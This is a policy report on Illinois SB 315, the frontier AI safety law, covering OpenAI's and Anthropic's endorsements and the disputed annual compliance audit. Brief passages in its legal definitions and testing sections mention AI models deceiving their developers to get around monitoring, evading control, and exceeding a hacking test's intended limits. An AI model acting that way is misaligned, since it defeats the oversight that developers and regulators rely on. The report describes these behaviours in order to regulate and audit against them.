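# OpenAI's and Anthropic's Endorsements of Illinois SB 315

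## The Illinois law and the companies it covers

Illinois Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, regulates the companies behind the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state to regulate these companies, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to pay for that audit, and both supported the bill while it was before the legislature. Other technology groups objected to the audit, which makes the two companies' support harder to explain.

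OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes a rival called Claude. The law uses size thresholds and doesn't name companies. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists both firms among the companies the law covers, and *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) adds Meta, the owner of Facebook.

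### Why a state wrote these rules

Congress could set one national rule for AI but has so far mostly stayed out of the subject. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), published by the news service Capitol News Illinois, reports that the Trump administration has taken a largely hands-off approach and that large Democratic-led states have stepped in to regulate AI themselves. President Trump had also issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI. In June 2026 he signed another order, on the safety of frontier AI, which sets up a government review of new models that is voluntary for developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). At the signing of SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass a similar law but had been unwilling to do so.

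The Illinois law applies to any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a covered model even partly in Illinois. Its effects extend well beyond the state because the big developers sell the same models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws together are in practice a national compliance standard. Legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, compared with about 20% of the population, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That estimate comes from the law's backers, but the conclusion would hold with a lower figure, since few developers would give up the market in even one of these states to avoid some paperwork.

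The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows the agency that administers it, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, to designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent. A developer that follows the designated federal rule then counts as complying in Illinois. The federal rule must require independent audits about as strict as the state's, so a voluntary review like the one in the June order would not be enough.

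### The models, developers and risks that the Act covers

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which are elementary calculations such as additions and multiplications. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California and New York use the same two thresholds.

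Jeremy Kudon, who directs a coalition of AI startups called the American Innovators Network, told legislators that these thresholds could cover more companies than intended. He argued that small firms often build on other companies' models and may have the computing used to train those models counted toward their own total. He also said that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in an industry growing this fast. The concern about computing has some basis in the bill's text, which counts the training behind a "preceding foundation model" together with what a developer adds. A startup covered for that reason would still have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

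The Act is aimed at catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
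- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

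The definition covers a narrow class of harms. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, said at the signing that the dangers were already real, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI. The shooting would probably fall outside the definition, because shooting people after taking inspiration from a chatbot fits none of the three forms. Biological weapons fit the definition better. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, testified that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build one.

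Two more terms carry much of the law. A safety framework (the Act's phrase is "frontier AI framework") is the document in which a developer states how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report to the state, and the Act lists four:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, and death or injury results;
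- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The law can require a report before anyone is harmed only in the deception case. Theft of a model's weights would require a report under the first item only if someone was hurt as a result.

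### What the Act requires

The Act sets two tiers of duties, and the heavier tier applies only to large frontier developers. The duties start on two different dates. The general effective date, January 1, 2027, applies to any duty for which the Act doesn't specify another date.

| Duty | Who owes it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028 |
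| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
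| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| File a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the decision to release a model, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. Each developer sets and publishes its own thresholds, and can be fined for breaking its own framework. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

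A transparency report is a shorter document about one model. It gives the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers make these assessments under their frameworks, which Illinois does not require until 2028, so in the first year this part of the report will rely on frameworks that companies already publish for California.

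A developer must report a critical safety incident to the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act, and the agency's annual report, due from January 2029, must anonymize and aggregate the incidents.

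The whistleblower rules mainly protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a responsible person in the company, about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Each quarter, they must share the disclosures with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in them. An amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act forbids retaliation against any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

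Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The section on fines mentions only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also provide transparency and incident reports. It also covers materially false or misleading statements by large developers about catastrophic risk. The emergency agency can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

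Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The Act also does not give developers a liability safe harbor, which would protect a company from liability for harm if it met stated conditions. Its duties apply in addition to those in other laws. The Act preempts, or overrides, local rules and leaves regulation of frontier models to the state alone, so Chicago, for example, cannot write its own rules.

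### How the bill became law

The Senate effort began on February 3, 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed a different bill, SB 3312, with the same title as the eventual law. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) includes the framework, the incident reports and a plan for a public cloud computing resource, but no audit. The synopsis of Didech's House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, does include an audit. That bill also would have required large chatbot providers to publish child protection plans.

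In April senators held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills. Legislators were also negotiating in private with the industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. SB 315 came out of those talks. Edly-Allen, who had also been sponsoring a Senate version of Didech's bill, told Moore that she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations, but she did not say whose they were.

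SB 315 began in January 2025 as a proposal to amend the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. It stalled that April. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which replaced the old text with the AI law. Because the old bill had already gone through two of its three Senate readings, the new text could reach a floor vote in ten days.

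The bill then passed both chambers within two weeks, according to the official actions in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Senators announced it on May 13, and the Senate Executive Committee backed it 13–0 the same day. On May 21 the Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill 52–5, with Republicans casting all five no votes. The House passed it 110–0 on May 27.

Schweikert reports that those amendments drew on requests from the emergency agency, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, so Anthropic helped edit the bill it was endorsing. The amendments moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028, added to what the framework must contain, introduced the disclosure statements and fees, and clarified the rules for auditors. They also won over some skeptics, including John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, who questioned the audit in committee on May 13 but was a co-sponsor by the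 end of the month.

The legislature sent the bill to Pritzker on June 26. He signed it in Chicago on Monday, July 6, according to Dougherty, who covered and photographed the ceremony, and to notes from several law firms, though Latham & Watkins gives the date as July 7. Dougherty's report misstates the effective date as 2028 and the property-damage threshold as $1 million. The enacted text sets them at January 1, 2027 and $1 billion.

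### What counts as an endorsement

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, supported SB 315 in a statement to the press on May 13. Anthropic's lobbyist James Hartmann testified to the Senate Executive Committee that his company supported the bill. A company can also support a bill by filing a witness slip, a form that records a person's or group's position before a committee hearing. On the Illinois General Assembly's form, *Executive Create Witness Slip*, witnesses state whom they represent, what position they take, and whether they will speak, submit a written statement or only have their appearance noted. Slips become part of the official record, according to the Illinois Municipal League's *How to File a Witness Slip* (2025).

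The ACLU of Illinois' *Illinois Witness Slip FAQ* explains that a group must file a new slip for each hearing, and that its position on an amendment is separate from its position on the bill and may differ. SB 315's text changed repeatedly between May 11 and May 21. Supporting the first version did not commit a company to supporting the last, and a company that testified in favor could still ask for changes. Capitol News Illinois reported after the House vote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed the bill throughout.

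## What OpenAI and Anthropic said about SB 315

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 315 on May 13, 2026, two days after Edly-Allen filed its text. OpenAI mainly argued that the bill matched the laws of California and New York and so moved the country toward a single standard, while Anthropic put more weight on the audit. OpenAI later praised the audit too, in a newspaper article published after Pritzker had signed the law.

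### The endorsements of May 13

OpenAI announced its support for SB 315 in *Intelligence as a Utility*, an issue of its policy newsletter, The Prompt. The issue, the newsletter's first to endorse legislation, also endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that aims to give young social media users safer default settings and their parents more control. It covered that bill in its subtitle and several paragraphs, and SB 315 in three sentences.

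OpenAI said the bill would set clear requirements on safety practices, transparency, incident reporting and accountability for the most advanced AI systems. It wrote that SB 315 "closely mirrors" the frameworks advancing in California and New York, and that Illinois would also require independent compliance audits. OpenAI accepted the audits but did not say whether it thought they were a good idea. It said it supported SB 315 because the bill concentrates on the most capable models and the gravest harms, and because it "further advances the emerging national framework for frontier AI safety."

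OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 appeared to be the first time it had backed third-party audits in a state bill, according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an issue of Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy. In the same week, OpenAI called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to develop auditing standards. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that the company would now do all it could to get SB 315 enacted.

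In a statement to Moore, also on May 13, O'Leary said that clear rules on safety, transparency, incident reporting and accountability were "increasingly important" as AI systems became more powerful. She said the country should ultimately have national standards, but that without federal action, the efforts in Illinois, California and New York were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach." She did not mention audits in the statement.

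OpenAI had been making this argument before SB 315 had any text on AI. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told the Illinois Senate's committee on AI and social media that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety because it had the resources, expertise and institutions. She also said Illinois, California and New York could pass aligned frameworks and so "help create a de facto national direction of travel," Dougherty reports. At the time, OpenAI was supporting a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which contained a liability safe harbor. In written testimony in May, Niedermeyer disavowed the safe harbor and said OpenAI had supported SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach and to harmony with emerging national standards. OpenAI gave much the same reason for backing two very different bills within about a month, so that reason explains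 little about what it liked about SB 315 in particular.

Anthropic made its support public at a Senate Executive Committee hearing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Executive Hearing Details* (2026) lists the hearing for 2 p.m. on May 13 at the Capitol in Springfield. Press accounts of Hartmann's testimony there mention Anthropic's support but not its reasons. OpenAI also testified for the bill. Schweikert reports that it again cited a national standard aimed at the "most capable" models and the worst potential harms. In her summary, that approach protects consumers while leaving smaller companies free to grow and innovate.

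### Statements on passage

After the House passed the bill on May 27, NBC News quoted a statement from OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* attributed the same words to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The statement credited the General Assembly with "real bipartisan leadership" and "a thoughtful framework for frontier AI safety." It called for clear expectations on safety, transparency, incident reporting and accountability as the technology advances.

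Those four items appear in the same order in the newsletter and in O'Leary's statement two weeks earlier. Audits are not on the list, unless OpenAI meant "accountability" to cover them. Lehane had told WIRED the week before that OpenAI's AI policy now centered on passing a series of similar state laws. OpenAI's statement would fit almost any state's bill, which suits that plan.

Cesar Fernandez, who heads Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, told NBC News that Illinois was set to be the first state to make large frontier developers have outsiders audit their "safety practices." He said SB 315 takes practices that "leading labs already follow voluntarily," such as publishing a safety framework, reporting transparently and protecting whistleblowers, and helps establish "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected ..." WIRED also quoted the baseline remark.

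Fernandez emphasized enforcement more in his statement to Capitol News Illinois (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). As models grow more powerful, he said, "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever." He also said that Illinois had set a new standard and that he hoped other states and the federal government would build on it.

Leading labs may have voluntarily begun the three practices Fernandez cited, but by May 2026 they could not simply have dropped them. California enacted a law that included all three in September 2025, and New York followed in December, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Fernandez did not list the audit among the things labs already do, so on his own account it was the main thing the bill would add.

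The endorsements are commonly read as a sign that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, published two days after the House vote, interpreted them this way. Fernandez's statement supports this reading for the framework, reporting and whistleblower rules, which Anthropic says are already normal practice, but gives little indication of how hard the audit will be.

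OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety and security practices align with new legal requirements. Crowell & Moring say that OpenAI released it on the day of the House vote and designed it expressly to align with the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI (2026) dates the announcement May 28, the day after the vote, and names California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the relevant requirements. The framework is weak evidence that SB 315 had already changed what OpenAI does, because California and the EU had given it enough reason to write one.

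In June, while SB 315 was still unsigned, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal policy on frontier safety. In it, OpenAI cited the bill, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act as examples of states "developing harmonized approaches," and urged the federal government to build on those approaches with a durable framework.

### The signing and the Daily Herald article

Anthropic had representatives at the signing in Chicago on July 6, according to Dougherty. The same week, the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, published an opinion article by OpenAI's O'Leary, *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. It is the longest public argument for the law from either company.

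O'Leary begins with what AI could do for jobs, research, education and health care in Illinois. She then describes the law's requirement that companies publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. "Even more significantly," she writes, Illinois requires annual independent audits to verify companies' compliance. She calls this "a more rigorous accountability requirement" that strengthens the model California and New York began. She treats the audits as the law's most important feature, whereas in May OpenAI mentioned them in half a sentence and did not include them among its reasons for supporting the bill.

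O'Leary then says that under the law, state officials will learn of the most serious safety incidents. She says Illinois "will not have to rely on companies simply asserting that they have complied," because auditors must have relevant technical expertise and no financial conflicts, and their fees cannot depend on what they find. The state's annual reports can recommend changes to the law, a process she describes as a feedback loop. She also mentions the whistleblower protections and the fines.

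Most of this is accurate, but the article makes the law sound somewhat simpler and more immediate than it is:

- O'Leary writes that developers must report an incident after determining that it has occurred. The 72-hour clock in the Act starts earlier, when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has.
- She writes that auditors' findings must go to state officials. Crowell & Moring's reading is that a developer must hand over the audit report when the emergency agency or the attorney general requests it.
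- She does not mention that the audit requirement starts in 2028.

The first of these would matter most in practice, since a company that waited until it was certain could miss the deadline.

O'Leary recommends the law as a "playbook" for other states and Congress. She uses OpenAI's term for this strategy, reverse federalism, in which states move toward matching rules that a federal law can later adopt. Crowell & Moring quote OpenAI as calling SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country." On July 15, Lehane (2026) described the law in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as another step toward a common national baseline.

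### Which company was first

Anthropic told WIRED in May that it was the first AI lab to support SB 315. This is hard to confirm for the bill itself, because its AI text was only two days old when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it on May 13. The text was still a proposed amendment, which the full Senate did not adopt until May 21, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

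The earliest dated statements are all from that day: OpenAI's newsletter, O'Leary's comment to Moore, and both companies' appearances before the committee. Anthropic may have privately told the sponsors earlier that it supported the bill. Both companies were in the negotiations, and legislators could well have shown them drafts. Private assurances would make the claim true, but there would be no public date to check it against.

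Anthropic has a much better case for having backed SB 315 before OpenAI if the bill counts as the continuation of an earlier one. Transformer describes SB 315 as "first introduced in February as SB 3261." Munis (2026) reported in Fortune on April 17, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that Anthropic was supporting SB 3261 while OpenAI was backing SB 3444. That would put Anthropic nearly four weeks ahead of OpenAI.

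Unlike SB 315, SB 3261 would have required developers to publish a child protection plan and held them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic also supported Didech's House bill, HB 4705, which Moore calls the more stringent plan. So Anthropic was an early supporter of this kind of law in Illinois and was willing to accept a stricter version. According to the public record, the two companies first endorsed SB 315 by name on the same day.

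### What part the companies had in the text

SB 315 follows the California and New York laws closely, and no published account credits either company with drafting it. Both helped shape it during the spring's negotiations, and O'Leary wrote in the Daily Herald that OpenAI "appreciated the opportunity to engage with Illinois policymakers as the bill took shape." Schweikert adds that legislators pursued a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists." She does not name the lobbyists, but OpenAI gave the same aim in nearly all its statements.

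The evidence on amendments is more specific for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic was one of four parties whose requests shaped the Senate's changes to the bill in May. Capitol News Illinois reports that those changes delayed the main deadline, clarified the rules for auditors, set out how to protect a developer's proprietary information, and stated that the bill gives private citizens no way to sue.

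The reporting does not identify who asked for any of the changes. Curran had complained in committee that the bill would let almost anyone serve as an auditor, so the rules on auditor qualifications were probably a response to him. The emergency agency was presumably concerned about the state's costs, which are covered by fees on large developers. Protection for proprietary information and an extra year to prepare most obviously help developers. Anthropic may have asked for one or both, but this is inference. Even if it did, the audit stayed in the bill, and clearer rules for auditors probably made it more workable.

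### How the reasons compare

The two companies' arguments treat the audit differently. If SB 315's main virtue is that it matches the California and New York laws, the audit is a drawback, because it is the bill's largest departure from them. Kudon, an opponent whose coalition represents AI startups, told legislators that the addition "violates the principle" that all three states would follow the same framework in the first year. OpenAI's statements in May did not address this objection. O'Leary's article in July did, by treating the three laws as one developing model that Illinois had improved. That is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument, because a company that wants states to improve on one another's laws, rather than adopt identical ones, no longer has the same grounds to oppose the next addition.

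Anthropic did not face this difficulty, because Fernandez did not base his argument on uniformity. He presented the audit as a first and wanted other governments to build on it. This fits Anthropic's practice of backing state bills that each add duties to the last. His other argument was about a baseline for every leading developer. If Anthropic already does most of what the law requires, the law mainly affects competitors that do less, though Fernandez did not name any or say what they would have to change.

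Neither company said much about the limits of the audit it was endorsing. The auditor will check whether a developer obeys the Act and follows the safety framework that the developer itself writes. Wisor, whose organization supported the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promised and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world." He wants outside experts to evaluate the risks of the models themselves and judge whether they are ready for release. O'Leary correctly writes that audits will verify compliance, but does not mention that a developer can comply and still release an unsafe model. Fernandez's phrase "safety practices" is even less precise.

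In their statements, the companies also did not say what they expect an audit to cost, whom they might hire, or whether they would commission one before the law requires it. These details would show how much they were agreeing to.

### Other developers

No other large AI developer publicly endorsed the bill while it was before the legislature. NBC News asked Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI for comment on the day of the House vote, and none replied immediately. Neither NBC News nor WIRED reported a position from Microsoft. The lack of an immediate reply does not show that the companies opposed the bill, and they may have preferred to let others speak for them.

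WIRED reports that the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as partners, wrote to legislators on the morning of May 27 asking them to oppose SB 315. The letter does not establish what each partner thinks, but Google did not publicly take a different view. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a "fierce tech lobby—minus Anthropic and OpenAI" working against the bill.

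Industry-funded groups ended up on both sides of SB 315. Build American AI expressed support for the bill only after it had passed, Transformer reported on May 29. The group is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Andreessen Horowitz also backs Kudon's group, the American Innovators Network, which had opposed the bill. OpenAI had distanced itself from Leading the Future earlier in May, and one of OpenAI's researchers called Build American AI's endorsement "a possible sign of improvement" in the fund's behavior.

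## What the audit requires, and who objected

Most of the organized opposition to SB 315 concerned the audit. The audit rules, in Section 10(d) of the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, are fairly exact about who hires the auditor and who sees the report, but much looser about how the auditor should do the work.

### From hiring an auditor to publishing the report

The annual audits begin in 2028, and a company that crosses the size threshold later gets 90 days to hire its first auditor. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2028 would be classed as large on January 1, 2029, and would have until about April 1 to hire one. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

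The developer picks and pays the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with people who know the technical side of frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists. No state agency licenses auditors or approves a developer's choice in advance.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning a stake in OpenAI or earning a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor might still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends stronger protections, such as standard contract terms that keep companies from seeking out a lenient auditor and waiting periods for people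 who move between AI companies and audit firms. Illinois requires neither of these, but the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or direct use of the model. An auditor could argue that either was necessary, but a reluctant developer would have grounds to disagree.

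The audit covers compliance with Section 10, which contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. The auditor can still check whether a company followed its own process for identifying and responding to incidents, because its framework must explain that process. Law firms have summarized the audit's scope differently. Cooley (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe an audit of compliance with the framework requirements, which is closer to the text.

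Section 10 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to compare the company's promises with its conduct. The resulting report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
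- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and the people involved, with the lead auditor's signature.

The words "substantially" and "material" leave the auditor to decide which lapses are serious enough to report.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. O'Leary was therefore right to say in the Daily Herald that auditors' findings go to state officials. The access on request that Crowell & Moring describe is in addition to this. The developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

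The developer makes the redactions and may remove information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Act exempts any unredacted copy in officials' possession from public records requests. This suggests that the drafters expected officials to see one in some cases, but the Act gives them no explicit right to demand one.

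A bad finding has no automatic consequence. The developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations and can keep selling the model. But the attorney general can sue a developer that has broken its own framework, and the audit report could supply much of the evidence. Cooley warns companies that these reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and may also be used in private lawsuits. The audit puts pressure on developers mainly through the risk of legal action and publicity. The maximum fine for skipping the audit is the same as for breaking the framework, so a company with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to skip the audit, though it would be hard to do so unnoticed.

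### Compliance audits and model evaluations

The Illinois law requires a compliance audit, which examines the company, although headlines often refer to audits of AI models. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), for instance, calls Illinois the first state to require "third-party audits of AI models" in its subtitle. In an independent model evaluation, outside experts test the model itself. They might try to get it to plan a cyberattack or explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and record how far it gets. They can also try to defeat the safeguards meant to prevent this.

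An evaluation's quality depends heavily on how the evaluators set it up. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that they disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities, and what resources they had. A compliance auditor would mostly need records of what the company did and when.

SB 315 does not require outside evaluation. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but the developer could truthfully say that it seldom does so.

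For example, suppose a developer promises in its framework to test before each release whether the new model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and to have a senior executive sign off on the results. The developer releases four models in 2028. The third is running late, and the team releases it without the test because it seems to differ little from the second.

The auditor asks for the test results and the signature for every release, and finds one set missing. This lapse would be hard to call immaterial, given what the test is for. The report would describe the skipped test, give the team's reason and perhaps recommend a release process that stops automatically when no result is on file. The company could redact sensitive details of its testing, but would struggle to justify redacting the fact that it had skipped a test. The attorney general could then seek a fine.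 If the company had also told the public that it tested every model, that statement might be a second violation.

If the framework had promised only to "carry out biological testing where appropriate," the company could say that it had judged the test unnecessary for the third model, and the auditor would probably have no deviation to report. If the framework had firmly promised a poor test, such as twenty multiple-choice questions before each release, the auditor would confirm that the company had asked the questions, even if they revealed almost nothing about the danger. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives a real example of wording too vague to audit: "we may also solicit external expert input." A developer could also remove a promise that had become inconvenient, as long as it published the change and a justification.

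Whatever the company's framework said, outside evaluators testing the third model might have found that it could help someone build a weapon. They probably would not have found that the company had skipped its own test, but an auditor reading the company's records would notice that.

Brundage and colleagues want audits that do both jobs and propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit should give. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper treats the first level as the best of current practice, recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considers the top two infeasible for now. The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it examines management and internal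 controls across the company, as the higher levels do, but does not require anyone to test a model.

### Who could do the work, and what outsiders already check

Wisor, of Secure AI, told WIRED that people broadly expected developers to be able to use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). He also named the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organizations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI. The accounting firms have long checked records and internal controls, while the research groups know more about AI models. The Act permits a team drawn from both, which would probably suit the Illinois audit best.

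There may be fewer auditors available than Wisor's list suggests. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief and lead author on the auditing paper, founded AVERI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he wrote that the group was "not trying to be the auditors exactly," though it planned some pilot audits. He described it as closer to a think tank.

OpenAI already allows a good deal of outside testing. It partners with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and says their work on model capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse has led to concrete improvements in its systems. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside partners testing its models' hacking abilities had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the test's intended limits. Some evaluations of this kind run with lowered safeguards, so OpenAI has been willing to give outsiders quite intrusive access.

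In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, access to major new models before and after release. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic also promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. That is close to a compliance audit, except that Anthropic set the terms and could change them.

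According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that both companies helped found, its members' own staff normally assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may confirm or supplement either step "where appropriate." Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Under the code, developers whose models could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access to test them, according to Fortune (2026).

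Both companies have already let outsiders test their models. SB 315 adds an annual examination of internal records and management, on terms the company does not fully control. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to nonpublic information through contracts they negotiate individually, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. Under the bill, a developer still chooses the auditor, but it cannot cancel a year's audit or keep an unfavorable report entirely private.

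The audit's cost is unclear. Kudon called it an "expensive requirement," according to Schweikert, but she reports no figure from him. Even a $5 million audit, a figure chosen only for illustration, would take less than 1% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. The staff time needed to keep records that an auditor can check might well cost more than the auditor's fee. Cooley advises developers to start early because systems for keeping such records can take a long time to build.

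### The case against the audit

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told WIRED that the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors" under a regime "that's all liability and no standards." NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns against internet regulation, made this argument in more detail. *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* (Bos, 2026) asked Pritzker on June 2 to veto the bill or at least strike Section 10(d).

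Bos conceded that qualified auditors might eventually emerge. But she objected that the bill required audits to follow generally accepted standards when none existed for frontier model safety, and included no process for creating any. It also had no method for certifying auditors. Developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk fines of up to $3 million, she wrote, though that maximum applies only to repeat violations.

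A developer can be fined under the Act for failing to have an audit "as required by" Section 10(d), which requires a competent auditor and accepted standards. A developer could hire a firm in good faith, publish the report, and then learn that the attorney general considers the auditor unqualified. Because nobody approves auditors beforehand, the developer has no sure way to avoid this. The Act doesn't rule out such a case against a company that made a reasonable choice, though the attorney general may be unlikely to bring one.

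Other groups made similar arguments:

- In CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that the audits could become "process for process's sake." She asked Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing, and to find out whether credible auditors existed and what standards they would apply.
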